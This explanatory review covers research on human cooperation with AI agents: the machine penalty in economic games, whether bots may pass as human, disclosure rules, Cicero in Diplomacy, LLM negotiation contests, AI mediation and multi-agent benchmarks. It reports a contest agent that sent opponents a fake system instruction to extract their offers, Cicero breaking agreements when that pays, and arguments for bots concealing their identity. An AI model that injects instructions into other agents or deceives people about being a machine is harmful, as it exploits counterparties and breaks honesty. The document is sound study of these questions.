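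Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that S++'s aspiration level fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot than when they did not. It stayed much higher in simulated games between two copies of S++. As the level falls, S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so people who cooperate little with a machine may get less cooperation from it. The effect did not escalate in this study, since people's cooperation with S++ stayed roughly constant. But Karpus and colleagues warn that future programs could also become less cooperative if they learn from how people treat them.

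### Low expectations, indifference and guilt

In their 2021 experiments, Karpus and colleagues asked people what they expected of their partners, which the 2019 experiment had not done. Participants from the United States played one-off games with either a person or an AI. The researchers programmed the AI to cooperate as often as people had in the same game, and told participants that its developers wanted it to reason much as people do.

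| | Prisoner's Dilemma, human partner | Prisoner's Dilemma, AI partner | Chicken, human partner | Chicken, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the partner to cooperate | 59% | 52% | 67% | 70% |
| Cooperated | 49% | 36% | 69% | 56% |
| Cooperated, among those who expected cooperation | 71% | 54% | 73% | 57% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but cooperated with it less. The gaps in cooperation are not conclusive on their own, because the researchers used one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would have put both gaps just outside the usual 5% threshold. The trust game provides much stronger evidence. Second players were less than half as likely to repay an AI's trust as a person's, and the game rules out low expectations as the reason.

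This also distinguishes the penalty from ordinary prejudice against people from other groups. According to earlier research that Karpus and colleagues cite, people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect outsiders to cooperate less.

How much people care about a machine's payoff depends on who receives it. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They then had 899 people in the United States make 30 choices each between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for the chooser. The table shows how often people chose the option that was worse for themselves.

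| Who received the partner's money | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|
| A human partner | 30% |
| An uninvolved person, through a machine | 24% |
| The programmer, through a machine | 24% |
| The machine, which kept it | 13% |
| Nobody | 9% |
| Participants received no information | 14% |

Giving the machine's earnings to a real person closed roughly two thirds of the gap between how people treated a human partner and how they treated a machine that kept its earnings. People who weren't told where the money went behaved much like those who knew that the machine kept it. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude from surveys that people form self-serving beliefs about where the money goes.

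Many experiments may therefore overstate the penalty for commercial machines, which usually earn money for someone. But a human beneficiary does not always remove the penalty. In some of their repeat experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the trust game, perhaps because an institution seems less deserving than an individual.

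People cooperated less with an AI even when another participant received its payoff. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the other player's decision. People who knew ChatGPT was deciding cooperated 49% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 56% when the other person decided. In a trust game, 62% trusted the other player when they knew ChatGPT was deciding, compared with 74% when the person decided. People also offered less to ChatGPT in the ultimatum game.

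Low expectations of the AI seem to have played a part here. Participants rated it as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. They also did worse in a coordination game with ChatGPT, where the share making the most common choice fell from 69% to 60%. Uncertainty about what ChatGPT would choose can explain this drop, but a lack of guilt can't easily do so. Karpus and colleagues may have found no such difference in expectations because they described their AI as similar to people.

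Asking participants to make separate decisions for a human and an AI partner may have enlarged the effect by suggesting that they should treat the two differently.

In *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2023), people and language models played versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that described the same game in different words. The wording strongly affected how the models played with each other. Anwar and Georgalos list the later version of this work among the studies in which people cooperated less when they knew they were facing an AI. If the wording of a game changes how players behave, it may explain some of the variation between studies in how much cooperation drops.

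The evidence about guilt is less direct. Karpus and colleagues found that people reported feeling less guilty about exploiting an AI, but they asked only after the game, and selfish players may report little guilt to justify their choice. Brain-imaging studies offer some indirect support. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* cites an experiment in which unfair offers from people produced a stronger response in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with negative emotions, than unfair offers from machines did. But the people in that experiment were being treated unfairly, and guilt comes from treating someone else unfairly.

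All three causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary by experiment. Indifference and a lack of guilt matter most when people can safely exploit a partner they know to be cooperative, while expectations matter more when people are unsure how the machine will play.

### Japan and the United States

If a lack of guilt causes the penalty, people who feel guilty about exploiting machines should exploit them less. Karpus and colleagues found this pattern when they compared their study in Japan with their earlier one in the United States.

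| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | United States, human partner | United States, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second players who cooperated in the trust game | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Players who cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans who did so rated theirs at 0.7. The Japanese participants also reported more guilt about exploiting an AI than Americans did about exploiting a person, which Americans rated at 1.5.

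The researchers warn that this is only a correlation. They suggest that people in Japan may be more inclined to believe that robots have emotions, or to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's earnings, but they tested neither idea. They also recruited the two groups from different online platforms at different times.

The study can't show that Japan has no machine penalty, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting a penalty as small as the one observed. There is better evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although it comes mainly from the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

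### Why the penalty sometimes disappears

Two experiments in 2026 found no clear penalty for partners that people knew were AI. GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a human partner when people could chat, and "fair" GPT-4 agents did about as well as human partners. Several differences in design might explain why the earlier results differed.

| Experiment | Could the players talk? | Did they keep the same partner? | AI partner | Penalty |
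|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | No | Yes | S++ | Yes |
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | No | One-off games | Program matching human cooperation rates | Yes, except in the Stag Hunt |
| Dvorak and colleagues | No | One-off decisions | ChatGPT acting for a person | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Cooperative or selfish GPT-4 agents | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Fair GPT-4 agents | Not significant |
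| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | Yes, within each game | GPT-5.2 | No |

The penalty lasted for 50 rounds with S++, so repetition alone does not remove it. Talk alone does not remove it either, since the cooperative GPT-4 agents could talk and still faced the penalty. In the two experiments without a clear penalty, the machine could talk and did not cooperate unconditionally. Neither experiment included human pairs who played in silence, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have appeared without talk.

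Talking with a machine probably helps people cooperate with it because they learn what it will do, not because it seems warm. Anwar and Georgalos cite a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that a message that makes people feel heard loses part of its effect once they know it came from an AI. Wang and colleagues report that human-like faces and emotional expressions have done little to reduce the drop in cooperation when people know their partner is a machine.

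The machine's persona may also change what people think is normal. Wang and colleagues paid students a bonus for correctly guessing how often other participants had cooperated. Students who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, higher even than those who had played with people. A student's estimate predicted their own cooperation better than any other perception the researchers measured. But students gave their estimates after playing, so they may have assumed that others had behaved as they had.

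Familiarity with AI is another possible explanation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues collected their main data between December 2017 and January 2018, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine. But Dvorak and colleagues found that the penalty was not significantly smaller among people who had used ChatGPT before, though it was among those with more positive attitudes to AI. This doesn't settle the question, because attitudes could have changed across the whole population, including among people who don't use chatbots. Repeating the 2019 experiment with new participants would show whether the penalty has shrunk.

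Labels may also matter less when people can't tell who did what. Mutzner and colleagues found no such penalty in groups whose members saw only the group's total contribution. People's cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether they believed one member was an AI. A machine can also do badly for reasons unrelated to its label, as S# did in the Block Dilemma when a person secretly played its moves.

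### Whether machines should be allowed to pass as people

If disclosure reduces cooperation, hiding a machine's identity could make both sides better off. Google's phone assistant Duplex drew attention to this possibility in 2018. It booked restaurant tables in a voice that could pass for a person's, with "ums" and "ahs", and critics called it deceitful.

The argument for concealing that a partner is a machine is that people who refuse to cooperate with it out of prejudice may harm themselves. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* gives the example of a help desk, where a bot might solve problems faster if callers took it for a person. People sometimes have good reason not to want information that would bias them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare concealment to blind auditions, in which the jury can't see the musicians. Major orchestras adopted these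 largely to reduce discrimination against women, but they also help juries choose better players.

The researchers point out limits to the comparison with blind auditions. A blind audition is fairer to the musician as well as more efficient. Discrimination against machines is not a serious problem in its own right, so efficiency is the only reason to hide a bot's identity, and doing so may conflict with respect for the person it deceives. The jury at a blind audition also knows about the screen, while a caller who mistakes a bot for a person does not know that anything is hidden.

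Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who interact with a machine must decide whether it may deceive them by passing as human. But a bot can't ask for permission without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree on a general policy beforehand. The researchers leave open whether such a policy would be ethical or acceptable to the public. Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher at Umeå University, told Scientific American that people should be able to find out afterwards whether they had dealt with a bot. She added that if she called customer service with a simple question, she would just want the answer.

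Dvorak and colleagues' results suggest that a public policy of concealing whether a partner is a machine could work, at least in the short run, even though everyone would know that any partner could be one. In one condition, participants knew that the other person could secretly hand the decision to ChatGPT, and they expected people to do so. They still behaved much as they did towards a known human. Karpus and colleagues warn that in the long run, people who can't tell the difference might start to treat other people as badly as they treat machines.

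The case for hiding that a partner is a machine was stronger in 2019, when disclosure seemed bound to reduce cooperation. Since then, people have cooperated with agents they knew to be artificial as much as with human partners in some games. Designers have less need to deceive people if a machine can get the same cooperation by explaining its plans. They should still be careful about what else they disclose, because Karpus and colleagues argue that people may find AI easier to exploit if companies and legislators advertise it as benevolent by default.

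### Disclosure rules

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act largely settles the matter by requiring providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Under the Act's timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. People must be told clearly and no later than the first interaction, so telling them afterwards, as Dignum suggests, would not be enough.

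The main exception applies when a reasonably well-informed, observant person would find it obvious that the system is an AI. Another covers some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes. The Act makes no exception for a machine that would get better results by passing as human, or for a public that has agreed in advance to let machines deceive it. But it does not stop a provider from adding an explanation of how the system will behave.

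California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. A bot that clearly discloses that it is a bot does not break this law. The law would cover a sales bot that posed as a person to close a deal, but probably not a bot that posed as a person only to cooperate better in a game.

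## Negotiating with people and mediating between them

A sales bot that haggles over a price is not given a table of payoffs, so S# could not begin the task. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes the simplest case. A buyer will pay at most b, a seller will accept at least s, and the two exchange offers and messages over several rounds. If b is larger than s, a deal creates a surplus of b − s for them to share, but neither knows whether there is a surplus or how large it is.

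Suppose a seller would accept £60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay £100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the Nash bargaining solution is £80. If the seller claims to need at least £80, the apparent halfway point rises to £90. If the buyer also claims to have only £70, no price fits both claims, and they may walk away from a £40 surplus, a mistake they would not make if they knew each other's payoffs.

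Negotiators also have to come up with the options themselves. An employer and a job candidate can combine salary, start date and holiday in many ways, and one of them has to think of a combination before they can agree on it. Negotiation researchers call bargaining over a single price distributive, because each pound one side gains is a pound the other loses, and they call a negotiation integrative if both sides can gain by giving way on the issues that matter less to them. Since the proposals come in words, a program also has to work out what a remark like "I could be flexible on the date" commits the speaker to.

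### How Cicero plans its moves and its messages

The best-known early program to negotiate freely with people is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, players first talk privately in pairs, where they can say anything, and then all submit their moves at the same time. One player's unit can support another's, so allies can take territory that neither could take alone, but players don't have to give the support they promised.

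Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a program that combines a language model with a separate planner. The researchers trained it on records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages. To write a message, Cicero works through these steps:

1. A model that imitates human players estimates how likely each move is, given the board and the conversation so far.
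2. The planner shifts these estimates towards the moves that would benefit the player making them.
3. Cicero chooses the move that does best against the predicted moves of the other six.
4. For the player it is writing to, it looks at the moves that player might plausibly make and picks the one that would help Cicero most.
5. The language model writes a message that fits both moves, and a set of filters decides whether to send it.

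The second step keeps Cicero from being either naive or paranoid. If τ(a) is the imitation model's probability for a move a, and Q(a) is what the move is worth to the player making it, the planner's prediction is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

A large λ keeps the prediction close to what people usually do, and a small one assumes that the player will do whatever pays best. For an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose England has promised to withdraw, and the imitation model puts the chance of withdrawal at 90% and of an attack at 10%. Attacking is worth 0.02 more to England. With λ at 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 12%, but with λ at 0.01 it rises to 45%. Cicero has no separate lie detector. It becomes wary of a promise when breaking it would pay. (The full method repeats the calculation for the players together, because what a move is worth depends on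 what the others do.)

Bakhtin and colleagues couldn't simply let the program learn by playing copies of itself, as programs for chess and Go do. One of their earlier programs, trained that way, was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly with several human players, because its play did not fit what potential allies expected.

In one example of how the planner works, Cicero is playing France, is fighting England and proposes a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own forces. If England replies angrily, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps fighting. If England agrees on the condition that France also leave two valuable territories, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because withdrawing them would leave France too exposed.

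Basing messages on a plan made them more reliable. Experts who read messages for 126 game situations judged that 93% of Cicero's were consistent with its planned moves, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board. The filters then removed most nonsense, and also messages that contradicted the plan or would have helped an opponent, such as one telling a neighbour that Cicero was about to attack.

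Cicero is therefore honest in a weaker sense than S#. It describes the move it intends to make at the time, but it recalculates after every message it sends or receives and plays its latest plan. Consistency with the conversation has little effect on its final choice. The planner adds λ × log τ(a) to the value of each move, with λ set to 0.003. Suppose the conversation makes keeping an agreement nine times as likely as breaking it. Cicero would still break the agreement if doing so were worth just 0.007 more on the scale of the England example.

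### Cicero's results against people

Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games in an online league without telling the other players that one of them was a program. Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equally skilled players would each average about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

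These results are strong, but they don't measure mutual cooperation. A score in Diplomacy is a share of a fixed total, so anything two allies gain comes from the other five players. Cicero needed allies to do well, and an alliance can be a fair compromise between its members, but no outcome of the game makes every player better off, as mutual cooperation does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

It is also unclear from the results how much the conversation contributed, because a player with excellent tactics might win while negotiating only passably. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero evaluated its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and didn't model how they might affect its relationships later in the game.

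### Tactics more than talk

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested Cicero's tactics and its messages separately. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. In some games the three sent full messages, in others only messages about moves, and in others random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained a copy only about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, and the true effect could easily be zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 more centres.

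That experiment can't show how much talk helps with people, who may be easier to win over than copies of Cicero. So the researchers also ran 24 games in which people filled two to four of the seven seats and copies of Cicero filled the rest. The players knew that programs were taking part. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but they held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. The comparison by country is more informative, and there Cicero averaged more supply centres than people did in every position, with a large lead as Austria (7.9 to 1.0) and a very small one as Italy (4.1 to 3.9).

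To measure deception and persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned moves before the conversation and used a language-processing program to extract promises and suggestions from the messages. They counted a commitment as broken when a player did not make a promised move, and persuasion as successful when a player made a suggested move that they had not already planned.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
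|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, and its suggestions to people succeeded about half as often as people's own suggestions. The commitment figures are rough because only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real. The measure of persuasion may also understate Cicero's influence, because Cicero tends to suggest moves it already predicts are likely.

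People nonetheless thought Cicero lied more than other people did. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor at spotting lies, correctly identifying only five in 2,276 messages from other people. They also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. By their own account, they sent 273 deliberate lies to Cicero (roughly 5% of their messages to it) and 45 to each other (roughly 2%).

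Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered communication. The evidence that it wins through strategy is good. Its apparent weakness in communication is harder to separate from the machine penalty, because players grew steadily better at telling which opponents were programs. Some of them may have ignored Cicero's suggestions because it was a program, and a person sending the same messages might have done better.

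### Warm and tough agents in a negotiation contest

Cicero needed a planner built for a single game, but a general language model can negotiate over almost anything given a prompt, and much recent research is about what to put in the prompt. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, modelled a contest on Axelrod's tournaments. They had 253 people write instructions for a negotiating agent, ran all the agents on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and paired every agent with every other. The first report covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

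The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. The chair negotiation was purely distributive, and the other two were integrative. Another language model rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on winning). The researchers then compared these ratings with the negotiation results.

| | Chance of a deal | Own gain when there was a deal | Joint gain when there was a deal |
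|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer agents | Higher | Lower | No clear effect |
| More dominant agents | No clear effect | Higher | Lower |

In the integrative tasks, warmer agents earned more overall because their extra deals more than made up for the worse terms. As a hypothetical example, an agent that closes 80% of its negotiations for 50 points each averages 40 points per negotiation, while one that closes 60% for 60 points each averages 36.

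Two of the entries MIT Sloan describes illustrate the pattern. One agent had instructions to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered, and other agents kept walking away from it. The other had instructions to behave like a therapist and build rapport, then use what it had learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well on every measure, so warmth here did not require generosity.

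The agent that claimed the most value did so by trickery. It sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers from opening to final, assured them that it would not see the answers, and then used those answers to bargain. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of agents, so it lost the overall prize. The overall winner prepared for each negotiation by systematically working out its goals, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal 81% of the time.

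The contest shows only a correlation, because the entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better ones in other ways. It is also mainly evidence about how agents treat each other. In a smaller part of the contest, 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and the ratings people gave after negotiating correlated moderately (0.54) with the ratings agents gave. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether people respond to warmth from an AI as they do to warmth from a person.

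### Agents that bargain on someone's behalf

Tough bargaining made no detectable difference when the goods were real. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, with some asking for hard bargaining and others for friendliness. Their agents then bargained with each other for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. With so few participants, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

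The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic ran parallel markets in which it randomly assigned each person a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was only $12. The employees did not notice the difference, rating their deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku on a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint. Agreements between two agents can therefore look like fair compromises to both owners even when one of them regularly loses out.

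However, a newer model does not always do better for its side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of supply-chain bargaining, reports that buyers made an average profit of $2,782 in negotiations by the small model GPT-4o-mini and $2,059 in those by GPT-5.2. Buyers earned more with GPT-4o-mini even though 15% of its negotiations failed and 12% of its deals were irrational.

People may also be unwilling to let an AI bargain for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently and knew only their own values. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate moved for the player. Players could decline the help on any turn, and their partners could not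 tell whether they had used it.

When players were asked which kind of help they would choose again, 44% named the advisor and 19% named the delegate, but only the delegate seemed to help. Human groups in an earlier study had captured 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to a delegate added about 8 percentage points, while the advisor and coach added almost nothing. The gain from the delegate is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10).

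Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to people weakening good proposals. Players tend to prefer even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, although an uneven trade can leave both sides better off if they value the colours differently. In the games with an advisor, accepted trades that began as AI proposals created about 20% more joint value than trades people devised alone. Time pressure may have contributed, since the AI took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, leaving players less time to consider its advice.

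Language models are not necessarily the best tool for such a well-defined game. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), programs that used Bayesian statistics to infer the other players' values captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains from trade. GPT-4o did about as well as people, at 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

### What people offer an AI

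The players in the chip game did not know when an AI was making the offer, but people who do know tend to offer the AI less. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people divide 100 points with another person or with an agent based on GPT. The first player makes an offer, the second can reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first can reject that and make a final offer. Each further stage multiplies the first player's payoff by 0.6 and the second's by 0.4.

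Purely selfish players can work out the result backwards. In the last stage, the first player could take nearly all 100 points, which two delays would reduce to 36. The second player must offer 60 in the middle stage, since 60 × 0.6 is also 36. That would leave the second player 40, worth 16 after one delay, so the first player needs to offer only 16 at the start. Offers above 16 can reflect fairness or a fear of rejection.

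People offered more to a person than to the AI. Telling them that the AI's earnings might go to another participant did not significantly raise their offers, but it made them more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI, and the two sides reached agreement sooner. Concern for the other participant seems to have affected what people accepted more than what they offered.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of being labelled as AI by using only human players. They put 2,234 people in groups of three to divide 12 points, and any two members could make a deal without the third. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human. The other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. Those labelled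 as AI also earned less in deals that all three players accepted.

Half the groups read that an AI player was acting for a human. This made little difference to the gap, though the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. A person who sends an agent to bargain may therefore get worse offers, even if the agent bargains as well as they would. This is a reason for caution about the gains in the chip game, where players couldn't identify delegates and so couldn't penalise them.

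### The Habermas Machine as a mediator

Helping people agree with each other is a different task from compromising with them. A mediator has nothing of its own to give up and no promise to keep, so a program could mediate very well and still do very badly in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The main example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote an opinion, and the program drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse.

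One of the program's two language models writes many candidate statements, and the other predicts how each member would rank them. The program then holds a simulated election in which each member's predicted ranking has equal weight. The voting rule prevents similar candidates from splitting the vote. Under a simple count of first choices, a statement that three of five people preferred could lose to one that two preferred if two near-copies of the first statement split its votes. The members then rank the best candidates themselves, criticise the winner in private, and rank revised versions.

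To compare the program with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, trained one member of each as the mediator, and promised the mediators a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. The groups preferred the program's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The program's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

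The program was thus modestly better at drafting a statement than ordinary people with some training. The human mediators were not professionals, and they could not revise their drafts after criticism.

Members' own views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points after mediation, and in one set of groups the proportion in full agreement rose from 23% to 39%. The score did not rise when people only read each other's opinions. But views converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may be due more to the procedure than to the AI.

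A program built to win approval could do so by siding with the majority. The researchers checked for this by placing each opinion and statement on a scale between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first drafts. After members criticised the drafts, that weight rose to 36%. Opinion still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

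### Objections to consensus as a goal

Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas did not think that discussion should be steered towards agreement. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who points out that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues respond to the general worry about consensus by arguing that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a shared view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ.

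That reply is reasonable, but it limits what the experiments show. Endorsing a paragraph about the voting age requires no sacrifice and commits nobody to act. People dividing money or land would have more reason to exaggerate their demands to the mediator and to reject a statement that conceded too much.

Tessler and colleagues concede that the private format also has a drawback, because people who write to a program miss the chance to build relationships with each other. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support this human and relational side of democratic participation. The program also doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. The follow-up paper *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) leaves such tasks to human moderators or other AI systems.

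Its main concern is whether mediation can reach large numbers of people without making the discussion shallower or less equal. The experiments used groups of about five, although a newer model could take in a thousand opinions at once. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies the participants as the bottleneck, because they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. Like a negotiator, such a representative argues for one side, and people may find it hard to tell how well it is doing. Anthropic's employees did not notice when a weaker agent got them worse deals.

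## Groups, unfamiliar partners and new games

A mediator such as the Habermas Machine can serve a group without being a member of it. A program that plays as a member often can't punish one player without hurting the others, a problem that doesn't arise in two-player games.

Suppose five players can each put 1 point into a pot, which is then doubled and shared equally among all five. If everyone contributes, each gains 1 point. If one player holds back, that player gains 1.6 and the other four gain 0.6 each. In a two-player game, S# would make holding back unprofitable by defecting in return. In this group, if one of the other four retaliates by holding back too, the free-rider still gains 1.2, more than the 1 point from contributing. If two retaliate, the free-rider's gain falls to 0.8, but the two players who still contribute lose 0.2 each.

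Groups also involve decisions that two players never face, such as whom to help and which side to take in a quarrel. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) note in their review *Human-machine social systems* that people may also treat each other differently once they suspect that machines are present. Good results with a single partner are therefore weak evidence of how a program will do in a group.

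### Two kinds of generality

A cooperative program is general if it succeeds with partners and in games that its designers did not build it for. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* similarly defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also benefit others, across many environments and partners.

New partners and new games need separate tests. A program trained only with copies of itself can fail with people, as one of Cicero's predecessors did. A program can also learn to work with many kinds of partners on one map and still fail on any other. The contest of 25 algorithms that S++ won varied both partners and games, but every game had a known payoff table and two players, each with two possible moves.

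### Melting Pot

Researchers at DeepMind built Melting Pot to test how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. The first version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 test scenarios. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 small two-dimensional worlds.

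A research team first trains a group of agents in one of these worlds for as long as it likes. The organisers then test the trained agents by mixing them with unfamiliar background agents. In "resident" scenarios, the trained agents are in the majority, and the organisers test whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In "visitor" scenarios, the trained agents are in the minority and usually have to work out and follow the background agents' conventions.

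In one of the worlds, 16 players share a field of 348 berry plants in three colours. A colour ripens faster when more of the plants are that colour, so a field of a single colour ripens three times as fast as an even mixture. Players get 2 points for a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one visitor scenario, four trained agents that prefer red join twelve background agents that plant green. A green berry is worth only 1 point to the visitors, compared with an average of 1.33 for a berry from an even mixture, but an all-green field produces three times as many berries. The visitors therefore do better to accept green than to keep replanting red.

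An agent's score is the average payoff of the trained agents in the scenario, rescaled so that the worst agent the researchers tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. Usually the worst is an agent that moves at random, and the best is one trained specifically to exploit that scenario.

The score leaves out the background agents' payoffs, so an agent can score as well by exploiting them as by cooperating with them. Agapiou and colleagues suggest reporting those payoffs as a secondary measure. The rescaling can also mislead. In a world called Coins, the random agent did so badly that every other agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks.

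Agapiou and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms and found that versions that pursued their own payoffs scored higher on average than versions that shared rewards during training. But in Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a shared river, only the versions that shared rewards learned to score significantly better than random. To do well in every game, an agent would need to be selfish in some and generous in others.

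Several entries in a 2023 contest with over 600 participants beat the established algorithms, according to the organisers' report, *Melting Pot Contest*. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed how the entries performed in 51 scenarios that the 23 competing teams had not seen. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it called for, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The highest-scoring entries outscored the others mainly in scenarios that called for none of these skills. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winning entry used rules that its designers had written by hand for each world.

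The marks were imprecise because some skills came up in only a few scenarios and others always appeared together. Still, the contest shows that a high score on a test of cooperation can come from being good at collecting apples.

### The Concordia contest

Melting Pot varies the partners but keeps each world fixed, as *Certifying cooperation* (2026) points out. The Concordia contest of 2024 varied more and replaced the maps with written stories, in which agents could succeed only by finding gains for others too. The 25 teams that submitted agents had to prepare them for five kinds of story:

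- friends with different tastes choose which pub to visit
- merchants haggle over the price of fruit
- workers decide whether to strike for higher wages
- the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Each agent described its attempted action in ordinary language, and a language model acting as "game master" determined what happened. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code and prompts around it. For the final evaluation, the organisers changed the time, place and number of players in the stories and brought in new background characters.

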